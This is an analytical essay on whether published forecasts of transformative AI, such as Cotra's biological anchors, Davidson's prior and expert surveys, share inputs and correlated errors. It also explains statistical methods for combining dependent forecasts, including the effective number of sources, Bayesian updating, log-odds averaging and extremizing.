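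Recent expert forecasts, like the computing models, have underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a 2030 score on a coding benchmark that AI systems matched soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best system at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Cotra and Davidson likewise underestimated how fast computing and algorithms would improve. Such shared errors make the two sources less than independent, though these examples all come from a single period of unusually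 fast progress.

### Separating private knowledge from repetition

The surveyed researchers seem to have largely ignored the biological anchors in Cotra's 2020 draft, which supports treating their 2022 answers as independent of it. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which they expected AI to be able to do every task moved by one year. Cotra's median was about ten years earlier than theirs, so the average should have moved further if many of them had adopted it.

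A report from METR in November 2026 had the opposite effect. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe their response in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. After the report, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revisions prompted by the report, along with many sceptical responses. Readers should update on METR's estimate because it is new evidence, but they should then give much less weight to each forecaster who revised their forecast because of it, unless that forecaster adds something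 METR left out.

Asking experts for their reasons can reveal shared sources even when there was no survey beforehand. The institute's panelists write explanations, which came to 1.7 million words in its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Those with high estimates often cited the same public statement by the head of Google DeepMind. An auditor who saw only the numbers could not spot this shared source. Some shared sources may still go unnoticed in written explanations because people can forget where they first heard an argument.

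Surveying the same people more than once helps to separate real changes of mind from noise. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels. Across the whole group, 15% raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Because large moves down were nearly as common as large moves up, much of the movement was probably noise or due to reasons particular to each person.

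An experiment would be better than any of these. Researchers could show a random half of a sample a summary of Cotra's report before asking for a date. They could ask the other half for a date without the summary, then ask whether they already knew the report. If the summary changed the first group's answers, and few people in the second group had heard of the report, the second group's answers would be fairly free of her influence, though they would still reflect the same public progress in AI.

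### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came close to running this comparison by accident. Its participants estimated some of the inputs to Cotra's model, including the price of computing, the cost of the largest training run and how efficiently people could train an image classifier. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the tournament in 2022. They forecast for four months, worked in teams, and had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved others' forecasts.

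Rose Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model but kept her estimate of how much computing a transformative model needs. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute also asked directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070. It defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output is more than 15% above that of any earlier year, a lower threshold than Cotra's 20% to 30% growth.

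| What the superforecasters' answers imply or state | By 2070 |
|---|---|
| Enough computing to train a transformative model is affordable, from their inputs to Cotra's model | 35% |
| AGI, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has a comparable effect, asked directly | 13% |
| Transformative AI, asked directly | 3.8% |

The superforecasters' direct answer was about a ninth of what the model produced from their own inputs. The gap isn't due to different people answering the two surveys, because the model still gives 35% with inputs from only the superforecasters who took both. The experts in the tournament gave 16% when asked directly.

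Part of the explanation is that the three rows describe different events. If each event requires the one above it, the superforecasters gave a 37% chance that affordable computing would lead to AGI, and a 29% chance that AGI would lead to 15% growth:

0.35 × 0.37 × 0.29 ≈ 0.038

On this reading, they doubted both steps. Hadshar's companion post quotes several teams who wrote that more computing might not be enough for AGI without new ideas. They may also have rejected the one large input they weren't asked about, Cotra's estimate of how much computing a transformative model needs. Someone who thinks it needs far more would not accept the 35%.

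Careless answers are another possibility. The follow-up survey also asked for the chance of growth above 15% by 2100, the same event as in the 2070 question but with thirty more years for it to happen. The superforecasters' median was 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. The experts' median fell from 16% to 10%, and the median for the AI specialists among them fell from 15% to 5%. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, so some people must have answered inconsistently, and they seem to have given higher numbers when the question mentioned AI. The follow-up survey offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion with teammates.

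The forecasters had come across the models. One team cited Cotra's revised dates, Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey, and suggested that it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to people who had thought hard about the question. It also reproduced Karnofsky's summary table and called his numbers very thoughtful because he had used several different approaches. Averaging that team's forecast with Karnofsky's would therefore count some of his evidence twice.

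Even so, most superforecasters clearly didn't adopt Cotra's conclusion. Their direct answers include a judgement missing from her model, that capable AI might not speed up growth much. That judgement has little bearing on when the AI will arrive, and on that question the difference shrinks to 35% against 13%. Both figures may also be too low because the superforecasters probably underestimated how fast computing was growing. By 2023, some of the tournament's computing forecasts for 2024 already conflicted with Epoch AI's estimates of what had happened.

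### Shared authors and outside reviewers

The surveys and the models also have people in common, since Grace commented on Davidson's prior, as did his colleagues at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky says the group's early ideas came mostly, perhaps entirely, from other people, and that on many factual points it relied on its impressions of what others who had thought about the topic believed. He agrees with critics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular.

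Readers of the reports then relied on the same few authors. *Deference on AI timelines* gives the results of an October 2022 survey of 91 users of two online forums where people discuss AI risk. Respondents named themselves and Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else when asked whose views on dates they relied on most. Karnofsky was in the next group. The survey's organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky, the biological anchors and the researcher Paul Christiano in one cluster because their views depend on similar assumptions.

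The survey was open to anyone, so the sample may not be typical. Some respondents who named themselves may also have absorbed more from others than they realised. An earlier post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suggested that everything the community knew about dates came from perhaps ten people. If so, a newcomer who hears similar dates from thirty people has learned little more than someone who asked those ten.

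Karnofsky's main reply to worries about insularity is that outsiders checked the work. Machine-learning researchers reviewed the biological anchors, economists reviewed Davidson's growth report, and academics who study probability and uncertainty reviewed his prior. Open Philanthropy published these reviews, including some significant disagreements. In Karnofsky's view, none of the disagreements showed that a report contradicted a clear expert consensus.

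Review coverage was uneven. Nobody had formally reviewed Roodman's model, though Davidson's growth report, which was reviewed, used much of its analysis. Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power went through an earlier process that didn't produce published reviews, although Open Philanthropy released notes from more than twenty conversations with experts. The lack of published reviews matters because so many other forecasts use Carlsmith's estimate.

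Outside review can make each report more accurate, and published disagreements give readers alternative values to try. If a neuroscientist had persuaded Carlsmith to correct a tenfold error, every forecast that used his figure would have improved. But the forecasts would still share the figure, and any error the neuroscientist missed would remain in all of them. An economist asked to judge the growth report has little reason to check whether a report on AI training uses the same brain estimate. Someone has to read the reports side by side to find that kind of overlap.

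## Estimating how much the forecasts overlap and what their agreement shows

### Changing one input at a time

Knowing that two forecasts share an input doesn't tell an auditor how much the input matters. The way to find out is to change it and see which forecasts move:

1. List every input of every forecast, including judgements and unstated premises, such as the premise that no war or worldwide ban stops AI research.
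2. Mark the inputs that more than one forecast uses.
3. Change one input to another value that an informed person could believe, or remove it, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Record which forecasts move, how far and in which direction.

The table below does this for the four lines of evidence. "Indirect" means the surveyed researchers didn't use the figure but had probably noticed the progress it describes.

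| Input changed | Growth extrapolation | Biological anchors | Semi-informative prior | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient output and population | Moves | No change | Moves only a side check | No change |
| Current economic growth | Moves by decades | Moves by about three years | No change | No change |
| Price of computing | No change | Moves by years | Moves by under a point | Indirect |
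| Spending on the largest training run | No change | Moves by years | Moves by about a point | Indirect |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | No change | Moves by years | Moves slightly, the opposite way | Indirect |
| Computing power of the brain | No change | Moves by years | Barely moves | No change |
| Computing used by evolution | No change | Moves slightly | Barely moves | No change |
| Experience needed to train a model | No change | Moves by a decade or more | No change | No change |
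| Chance of success in the first year | No change | No change | Moves a lot | No change |
| Wording of the question | No change | No change | No change | Moves by up to 77 years |
| Outlook shared by colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably little |

Davidson's 30% chance of explosive growth has no column because he calculated it from the other forecasts, so it would move whenever they did.

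In most rows, only one forecast moves much, even when two reports share the input. This is the best evidence that the four lines are distinct. For example, if the brain performed ten times as many operations as Carlsmith estimated, Cotra's median would move roughly four to eight years later, depending on whether the neural network also needed ten times as many parameters. The part of Davidson's prior that uses the same figure would only go from 13% to 14% for 2036.

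The last row is the hardest to test, because nobody can remove an outlook from a report and rerun the calculation. The nearest substitute is asking outsiders for the judgements, as the 2022 tournament did when superforecasters estimated several of Cotra's inputs. Their answers gave later dates than hers, and some of the difference may come from an outlook she shared with her colleagues. But the superforecasters probably underestimated the growth of computing, so their figures aren't a neutral standard.

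### From shared inputs to correlated errors

A forecast's error is the difference between its date and the true one. The correlation of two forecasts' errors, written r, measures how strongly they tend to miss in the same direction. It is 1 if they always miss together, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if one forecast tends to be early when the other is late.

An auditor can roughly estimate r from the table. For each shared input, the auditor divides the change that a typical mistake would cause in each forecast by that forecast's total uncertainty, then multiplies the two fractions. Adding these products across all the shared inputs gives r, provided that mistakes in different inputs are unrelated.

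Suppose a typical mistake about the price of computing moves Cotra's date by half of its total uncertainty, but Davidson's prior by only a twentieth of its own. That input adds 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, to the correlation. If it moved both by half, it would add 0.25. An input that pushes the forecasts in opposite directions, as the speed of algorithmic progress does here, lowers the correlation. Two forecasts that share many inputs can therefore be less correlated than two that share only one, if that one dominates both.

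This method still misses inputs that are different but tend to be wrong together. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled each expert's estimate as a weighted average of some cues (pieces of information) plus the expert's own random error. Of the five factors in the model, the correlation between the cues mattered most. If two experts each rely on a single, different cue and make no random errors, their estimates in the model are exactly as correlated as the two cues.

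When companies spend more on computing, chips improve and AI systems become more impressive. That spending can therefore influence both Cotra's forecast, which used chip prices, and the surveyed researchers' forecasts, which used their impressions of recent AI systems, even though the two had no number in common. Someone who extrapolates from either chip prices or such impressions during an unusual boom will be too optimistic. The "Indirect" entries in the table matter for this reason, though they are the hardest for an auditor to assess.

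### How many independent forecasts the four are worth

Suppose that n forecasts are equally reliable, that their errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared error, if none is biased), and that every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m fully independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

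m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this equivalence for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They described the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide as remarkably low, and the table illustrates this.

| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 4 sources | 10 sources | Any number of sources |
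|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 | under 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | under 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | under 1.25 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand forecasts is less accurate than the average of two independent ones. Averaging removes the errors particular to each forecast but leaves the error they share. If each forecast typically misses by 20 years, the average of four misses by about 10 years if they are independent, 16 if their correlation is 0.5, and 18 if it is 0.8.

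The 2021 forecasts don't fit the formula's assumptions well. Their correlations differ from pair to pair, but the mean correlation is enough for a simple average of equally reliable forecasts. If the survey and the biological anchors had a correlation of 0.5 and each of the other five pairs had 0.1, the mean would be about 0.17 and the four forecasts would be worth about 2.7 independent ones.

That figure is too high because it treats all four as equally good estimates of one date, when only the survey and the biological anchors estimate that date. At a correlation of 0.5, those two are equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasts. The number of independent forecasts that matters most for Karnofsky's mid-century date is therefore between one and two, whatever the exact correlation.

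### Why nobody can measure the correlation

Comparing two weather forecasters' predictions with the weather on hundreds of days shows how correlated their errors are. Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet and will arrive at most once, so each forecast of its arrival will have at most one error to compare. If Cotra and the surveyed researchers both turn out to have predicted a date twenty years too late, they could have made the same mistake or two separate ones.

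Forecasters can learn something from smaller predictions that can already be checked. For example, Cotra's model and Davidson's takeoff model both underestimated the speed of algorithmic progress. This shows that forecasts can share an error, but a single example from two closely related models isn't enough to estimate r reliably, especially for the other pairs.

Published correlations between experts can't fill the gap either. Broomell and Budescu list studies in which experts' estimates had correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between estimates, not errors, and estimates can be highly correlated even when their errors are independent. Suppose two thermometers on one wall each have an independent error with a variance of 1, and the temperature varies with a variance of 9. Their readings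 have a correlation of 0.9, although their errors have none. Putting 0.9 into the formula would count the two thermometers as barely more than one.

Similar dates are also a poor guide to whether two forecasts are accurate. Cooke (2025) analysed expert judgements on questions whose answers later became known, and found in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

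The remaining option is to estimate r by judgement. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared ways of getting people to estimate how strongly two variables are related. Asking for the correlation directly gave less variable answers than working it out from other questions, and averaging the results of several methods could improve accuracy. The subjects were estimating relationships between ordinary variables, which is probably easier than judging whether forecasters will go wrong together. Still, the result suggests it is reasonable to have several people who have read the reports each estimate r, both directly and from the input table. The auditor should then use the whole range of estimates in later calculations, since the difference between an r of 0.2 and one of 0.8 outweighs any precision the formula offers.

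### When varied evidence confirms more

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence, all else being equal. Karnofsky's appeal to "multiple angles" relies on something like this thesis, which has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found some of them with a simple model. A scientist tests a consequence of a hypothesis using an instrument that may not work. A working instrument always reports correctly, while a broken one gives a positive or negative report at random. In one of their cases, the hypothesis starts with a 50% probability. The consequence holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The instrument has a 20% chance of working, and a broken one gives a positive report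 20% of the time.

Two positive reports from separate instruments raise the probability of the hypothesis to 77%, but two from the same instrument raise it to 80%, because the added trust in the instrument outweighs the loss of independence. A broken instrument would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works. Together, the two reports raise the chance that it works from 20% to 76%, compared with 46% for each of two separate instruments.

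This exception needs fairly special conditions. When both reports concern the same consequence, one instrument beats two only if

chance it is broken × chance a broken one reports negative > 1/2

In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. For a forecast of transformative AI, a positive report might be a date before 2100. The exception would then apply only if worthless forecasting methods usually didn't give such dates. There is little reason to believe that, since someone with a worthless method can easily arrive at a date a few decades away. If worthless methods give dates before 2100 at least half the time, the product can't exceed one half, and separate sources are better.

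The model also assumes that a broken instrument gives random, independent reports, whereas real faults tend to repeat. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) assumes instead that an unreliable source has a systematic bias. Under that assumption, the thesis holds again when fully shared sources are compared with fully separate ones. With the numbers from the example, one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 65%. A second report from the same source leaves it at 65%, because a source biased towards positive reports was certain to give another. A second positive report from a separate source raises it to 77%.

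Claveau's version fits AI forecasting better because a wrong input skews a model's output in the same way on every run. The date from Davidson's takeoff model was much like a second reading from the biased instrument that produced Cotra's date.

The thesis still has exceptions. When Claveau allowed sources to be partly independent, the thesis failed in some cases where the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier (2017) then found that it can fail even when the sources are probably reliable, if someone tests different consequences of the hypothesis instead of testing the same one twice.

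Suppose a source is 80% likely to be reliable, and if it isn't, it is equally likely to be biased towards positive or negative reports. It tests consequences of a hypothesis, each of which holds 30% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 71%, but a second positive report from the same source, on a different consequence, lowers it to 63%. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences hold only 9% of the time, so the two positive reports raise the chance that the source is biased towards positive reports from 10% to 73%.

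Three of the four lines of evidence about AI came from colleagues working on different parts of one question. If every report had pointed strongly to transformative AI this century, an outsider could reasonably have grown more suspicious of the group with each one. But the results were more mixed. Davidson's prior gave a 20% probability by 2100, and he called stagnation highly plausible in his growth report. These results are awkward for the group's main claim, so they are some evidence against a strong bias, though they don't rule out a milder one.

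A biased source may also respond partly to the truth. For example, a sponsored drug trial may exaggerate the benefits of all drugs but still find larger benefits for good ones. Osimani and Landes (2023) studied such sources in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. In their model, repeating the same study confirms more than varying it if a positive result from a biased study would have a higher likelihood ratio than one from an unbiased study. They conclude that the value of agreement depends on how the sources might fail. Claveau and Grenier similarly accept the variety of evidence thesis only as an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

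### Which explanations agreement rules out

Variety can also help by ruling out rival explanations, even when the forecasts are partly dependent. Bovens and Hartmann discuss this idea, which earlier philosophers proposed, using a patient who may have Lyme disease. Vomiting and fever fit the diagnosis but also many other illnesses, while a recent tick bite and a characteristic rash fit few others. Bovens and Hartmann agree that evidence like the bite and rash separates competing hypotheses better, but they doubt "variety" is the right word for this property, since a single symptom could have it.

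For the AI forecasts, the competing hypotheses are the ways a mid-century date could be wrong. Suppose a reader of Cotra's report thinks there is a 50% chance that her date is about right, a 25% chance that it is wrong because of her calculations from the brain, and a 25% chance that it is wrong because she put too much weight on a boom in computing. The reader then learns that the survey gives a similar date. The chance of that was 80% if her date is right. It was also 80% if she put too much weight on the boom, because the researchers surveyed were watching the same boom. It was only 20% if her brain calculations were the problem, because the researchers didn't use them.

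| Explanation of Cotra's date | Before the survey | Chance of a similar survey date | After the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| About right | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Brain calculations misled her | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| Computing boom misled her | 25% | 80% | 31% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern is general. Agreement makes the reader more confident in the date because it nearly rules out one way of being wrong, but it also makes the shared error more likely. A reader who already has the survey should next look for evidence that would come out differently if the boom were causing that error, which a second survey of the same researchers would not provide.

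The calendar version of Davidson's prior is such evidence because it takes no account of recent progress, but its probabilities are much lower. The growth curve also has different premises, so its agreement with the other dates would help rule out the explanation that people who work on AI exaggerate its importance. But most of that agreement disappears once the curve starts from the real growth rate. The two lines of evidence whose premises differ most from Cotra's therefore do little to confirm her date, and the line that best confirms it is exposed to the same boom as her forecast.

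### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem for years. In a project called CMIP, research centres around the world run the same experiments on their models. People often average the results as if each model were a separate source, even though modelling teams build on earlier models and borrow parts from one another.

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, showed that related climate models produce similar results. They compared how temperature or rainfall varied across the globe and over time in each model's control simulation, a run without added greenhouse gases, and used a clustering method to group similar models. Models from the same institution tended to group together, as did successive versions of one model and models that shared a version of the same atmospheric component.

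The climate models in the next generation weren't independent of one another either. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most of them were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. But the new models matched observations better, and the poorest ones were gone. Common ancestry can spread improvements as well as mistakes, so a dependent model may still be the best one available.

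Kuma et al. (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, examined the ancestry of climate models' code. They warn that shared code makes the models' results statistically dependent and can bias averages across them. The problem grew between the fifth and sixth generations of CMIP, partly because individual models contributed more runs. Several of the newer models also predict much more warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide than broader assessments of the evidence do. If these models are related, a simple average counts their shared features several times.

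One remedy is to average within each family first and then across families. Suppose six related models predict 5 degrees of warming and four unrelated ones predict 3 degrees. The simple average is 4.2 degrees. Treating the six as one family lowers the average to 3.4 degrees, because the 5-degree prediction is now one of five values instead of six of ten.

The same grouping would put Cotra's model, Davidson's takeoff model and *GATE* with its default settings in one family, since all three get their training requirement from her work. The calendar version of the semi-informative prior and Roodman's curve would fall outside that family.

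AI forecasters, however, have less output to compare than climate scientists do. A climate model produces temperatures for every region and season, so scientists can look for detailed similarities between related models and compare all of the output with the real climate. An AI forecast usually produces one curve of probability over time. Two unrelated forecasts can easily have similar curves, and two closely related ones can differ by decades if they use different weights, so the auditor has to find the connections in the documentation.

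### Counting too much and discarding too much

People tend to ignore overlap even when they have been told exactly what it is. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this with a guessing task in which four computers each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate of an unknown number. One group of 47 people saw all four estimates. Another group of 47 saw the first computer's estimate and the average of that estimate with each of the other three. Both groups knew how the information reached them and answered control questions to show it.

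In one round, the four original estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, each the average of 12 and one of the original estimates. They could recover the originals by doubling each number and subtracting 12. Averaging the numbers they saw would give 9.88, because the 12 counted toward all of them. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

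Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant's answers over ten rounds on a scale where 0 means handling the overlap correctly and 1 means ignoring it completely. The median was 0.05 in the group with separate estimates and 0.68 in the group with overlapping ones. When the rewards were tripled, the median among people who received overlapping reports was still 0.65. A short hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries were doing lowered it to 0.09, because most people could do the arithmetic but hadn't noticed that they needed to.

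The mistake persisted when Enke and Zimmermann had 288 people trade assets whose values matched the unknown numbers, with feedback after every round. Traders with overlapping information again had a median near 0.7, and they pushed prices too high or too low in the direction double counting predicts. In an early version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann found the same tendency when people estimated German economic growth from two newspaper articles that reported related forecasts.

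The true number in the round described above was 10, so the people who double-counted came closer than those who reasoned correctly. Over many rounds that luck evens out. But forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can be tested only once, so someone who treated four overlapping forecasts as independent could still have the most accurate date.

Readers of Karnofsky's table have a harder task than these participants, who could see a diagram of the overlap. The success of the hint suggests that the table could easily be improved by printing the source of each forecast's most important input next to its date. A reader who sees "training requirement from Cotra" beside three dates is much less likely to count them as three independent forecasts.

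People can also overcorrect by discarding a line of evidence just because it shares something with another. Broomell and Budescu cite earlier work showing that averaging estimates always helps to some extent unless they are perfectly correlated. They also describe Robin Hogarth's formula for when a weaker source is worth adding. Suppose an expert's estimates have a correlation of 0.60 with the truth. Averaging them with those of an equally good expert who nearly always agrees with the first (a correlation of 0.9) raises the correlation with the truth to 0.62. Averaging them instead with those of a much worse expert, whose estimates have a correlation of only 0.40 with the truth but 0.2 with the first expert's, raises it to 0.65.

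Davidson's prior is the forecast most likely to be rejected as a copy of the biological anchors, because it uses so many of Cotra's figures. Without them, its estimate for 2036 falls only from about 8% to 6%, so an auditor can use the 6%, or keep the 8% and allow for a small correlation. Leaving a forecast out altogether makes sense when nothing separate remains after the shared input is removed, as with the AI date that *GATE* gives at its default settings.

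## Methods for combining forecasts that share information

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several probabilities into one. Every pooling rule depends on an assumption about how much evidence the forecasts share, so different rules can give very different answers from the same forecasts. If two forecasters both say 40%, averaging gives 40%, but the right answer could be 64% or even 80% if they used separate evidence. An auditor who has estimated the overlap can choose a rule that fits it.

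### Merging the inputs

The surest way to avoid double counting is to build one model in which each shared input appears once. Suppose two models both depend on the price of computing, which is equally likely to keep falling or to stall. The first model forecasts transformative AI in 20 years if prices keep falling and in 40 years if they stall. The second forecasts 30 and 50 years. A merged model applies the same price scenario to both, so their average is 25 years if prices keep falling and 45 years if they stall.

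Someone with only the published results might treat the two forecasts as independent, which allows prices to fall in one model and stall in the other. Half of the probability would then be on an average of 35 years, which neither scenario produces. The average would also look more precise than it is, with a typical error of 7 years instead of 10.

For a probability, the calculation is

P(H) = sum over x of P(x) × P(H | x)

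where H is the claim and x stands for the possible values of the shared inputs. Particle physicists do something similar when they combine experiments. Each experiment has a likelihood function, which gives the probability of its data for every possible value of the unknown quantities. If the experiments are otherwise independent, physicists multiply these functions together and make sure that any unknown the experiments share, such as an uncertain property of the accelerator, has the same value in both. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, calls this the most rigorous and accurate method. Two teams at the Tevatron collider used it to combine their measurements of single top quarks. Often it isn't possible, because teams haven't released their likelihood functions or have built them in incompatible software.

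Merging forecasts into a single model suits those with documented inputs, such as the biological anchors and the computing version of Davidson's prior. The merged model can't include the expert survey, because nobody recorded how each researcher arrived at a date. It also has only one structure, so if its builder leaves out something important, there is no second model to reveal the omission.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

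When an auditor has only the forecasters' probabilities, the next option is Bayesian updating. Suppose two forecasters start from the same prior and then each look at some evidence. If their evidence is conditionally independent, the combined odds are

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ / prior odds

Multiplying two forecasters' odds counts their shared prior twice, because each forecaster's odds already include it. Dividing the product by the prior odds removes the extra copy, and each additional forecaster requires one more division. *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures* (Levy and Razin, 2020) uses this rule as its benchmark for someone who ignores correlation.

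If the prior is 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and both forecasters reach 40% (2 to 3), each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8/3, or about 2.7. Independent evidence justifies 64%:

(2/3 × 2/3) / (1/4) = 16/9

If both forecasters looked at the same evidence, the second adds nothing and the combined forecast is 40%. If their evidence partly overlaps, the auditor can split each likelihood ratio into a shared part and a private part, then count the shared part once. If each part is 1.63 (since 1.63 × 1.63 ≈ 8/3), the combined odds are 1/4 × 1.63 × 1.63 × 1.63, with one factor for the shared part and one for each forecaster's private part, which gives 52%.

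The combined forecast depends heavily on the prior. If the evidence is independent, the same two forecasts of 40% combine to 80% if the prior was 10%, but to only 31% if it was 50%, because forecasters who fell from 50% to 40% have both found evidence against the claim. The rule is therefore unusable if nobody knows the forecasters' priors, and it gives the wrong result if the auditor assumes a common prior when theirs differed.

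Evidence gathered separately isn't necessarily conditionally independent. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example, restated here with cards. Someone draws one of four cards, A, B, C or D, and the chance of some event depends on the card. One forecaster learns only whether the card is A or B, and the other learns only whether it is A or C. Neither answer helps to predict the other.

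| Chance of the event if the card is | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Second version | 90% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

Suppose both forecasters hear "yes". In both versions, the prior was 50% and each forecaster says 60%. Together their answers show that the card is A, so the right combined probability is 60% in the first version and 90% in the second. The multiplication rule gives 69% in both. Pollock makes the general point in *Joint Probabilities* that the probability of a conclusion given each source separately doesn't determine its probability given all of them.

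### Averaging probabilities or log odds

Averaging doesn't require a prior, which is one reason people use it so much. The simplest version adds up the probabilities and divides by their number. Another version averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging forecasts of 10% and 50% gives 30%. Averaging their log odds gives 25%, because the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is 1 to 3. The two methods differ more when one forecast is close to zero. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the average probability is about 25%, but averaging the log odds gives 9%.

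Simple averaging and averaging log odds also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the forecasters in the first example all learn something with a likelihood ratio of 4. Updating separately moves them from 10% and 50% to 31% and 80%. Averaging the log odds of their new forecasts gives 57%, the same as updating the pooled 25% directly. Simple averaging gives 55% if the forecasters update before pooling, but 63% if the pooled forecast is updated instead. Averaging log odds is therefore convenient when forecasters keep reacting to the same public news.

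Both methods keep the combined forecast between the lowest and highest forecasts, so two forecasts of 40% always combine to 40%. That is correct if the forecasters have the same information and differ only through small errors of judgement. If they have different information, averaging discards some of it.

### Rival models and separate evidence

Two models are rivals if at most one of them can be right. Cotra's biological comparisons are rivals in this sense, because training a transformative model can't require both 10^28 and 10^41 operations. For rival models, the correct probability is a weighted average:

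P(H) = w₁ × P(H | model 1) + w₂ × P(H | model 2) + …

Each weight is the chance that its model is the right one, and the weights add up to 1. This explains why pooling first gave the correct average for rival models. The model that gave 50% made the new evidence more likely than the model that gave 10% did, so its weight should rise from 50% to 66%. With the new weights, the average of 80% and 31% is 63%, the same as pooling first.

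Forecasters should combine separate pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, because each piece adds information. If a fingerprint and a witness would each raise the probability of a suspect's guilt from 20% to 40% on their own, averaging the two gives 40%, as if the witness had added nothing.

People often average several forecasts and then describe the result as if the evidence had accumulated. Karnofsky's probability for 2100 is no higher than the survey's or the biological anchors', which looks more like averaging, but his phrase "multiple angles" suggests accumulation. A forecaster can defend either method, but readers need to know which one produced the number. If a forecaster averages and then becomes more confident because the forecasts agree, they have switched to accumulation and need to defend the independence it requires.

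Owen Cotton-Barratt drew this distinction in a comment on Karnofsky's GiveWell essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He thought that neither description could be exactly right, since no model is entirely accurate and models are rarely independent. He also warned against splitting the difference between two confident models that radically disagree, because it is more likely that one of them is badly wrong than that the truth lies halfway between them.

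Cotton-Barratt also warned that near-copies of a model distort an average, as related climate models do. Adding a slight variation of model A to an average of models A and B moves the result towards A, although the variation adds little information. He proposed dividing A's weight between the two versions.

### Pushing the average away from the prior

Averaging probabilities tends to give too moderate an answer when forecasters know different things. Satopää and his co-authors illustrate this with a coin picked at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. A forecaster who sees the coin land heads once should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If a second forecaster saw the same flip, the combined answer is still 2/3. If the second forecaster saw a different flip of the same coin, also heads, the combined answer should be 4/5, but both forecasts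 are 2/3, so any average of them is also 2/3.

Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average closer to 0 or 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives another reason to extremize. Someone whose true estimate is 98% can err downwards by a lot but upwards by only two percentage points, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Taking the median avoids this problem, and averaging log odds arguably does too, so the main reason to extremize an average of log odds is that forecasters know different things.

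A general version of the formula is

combined odds = prior odds × (pooled odds / prior odds)^α

where the pooled odds are the geometric mean and α sets the size of the push. Setting α to 1 leaves the average unchanged, as it should if everyone has the same information. Setting it to the number of forecasters gives the multiplication rule for independent evidence. In the earlier example with a 20% prior, α = 1 gives 40% and α = 2 gives 64%.

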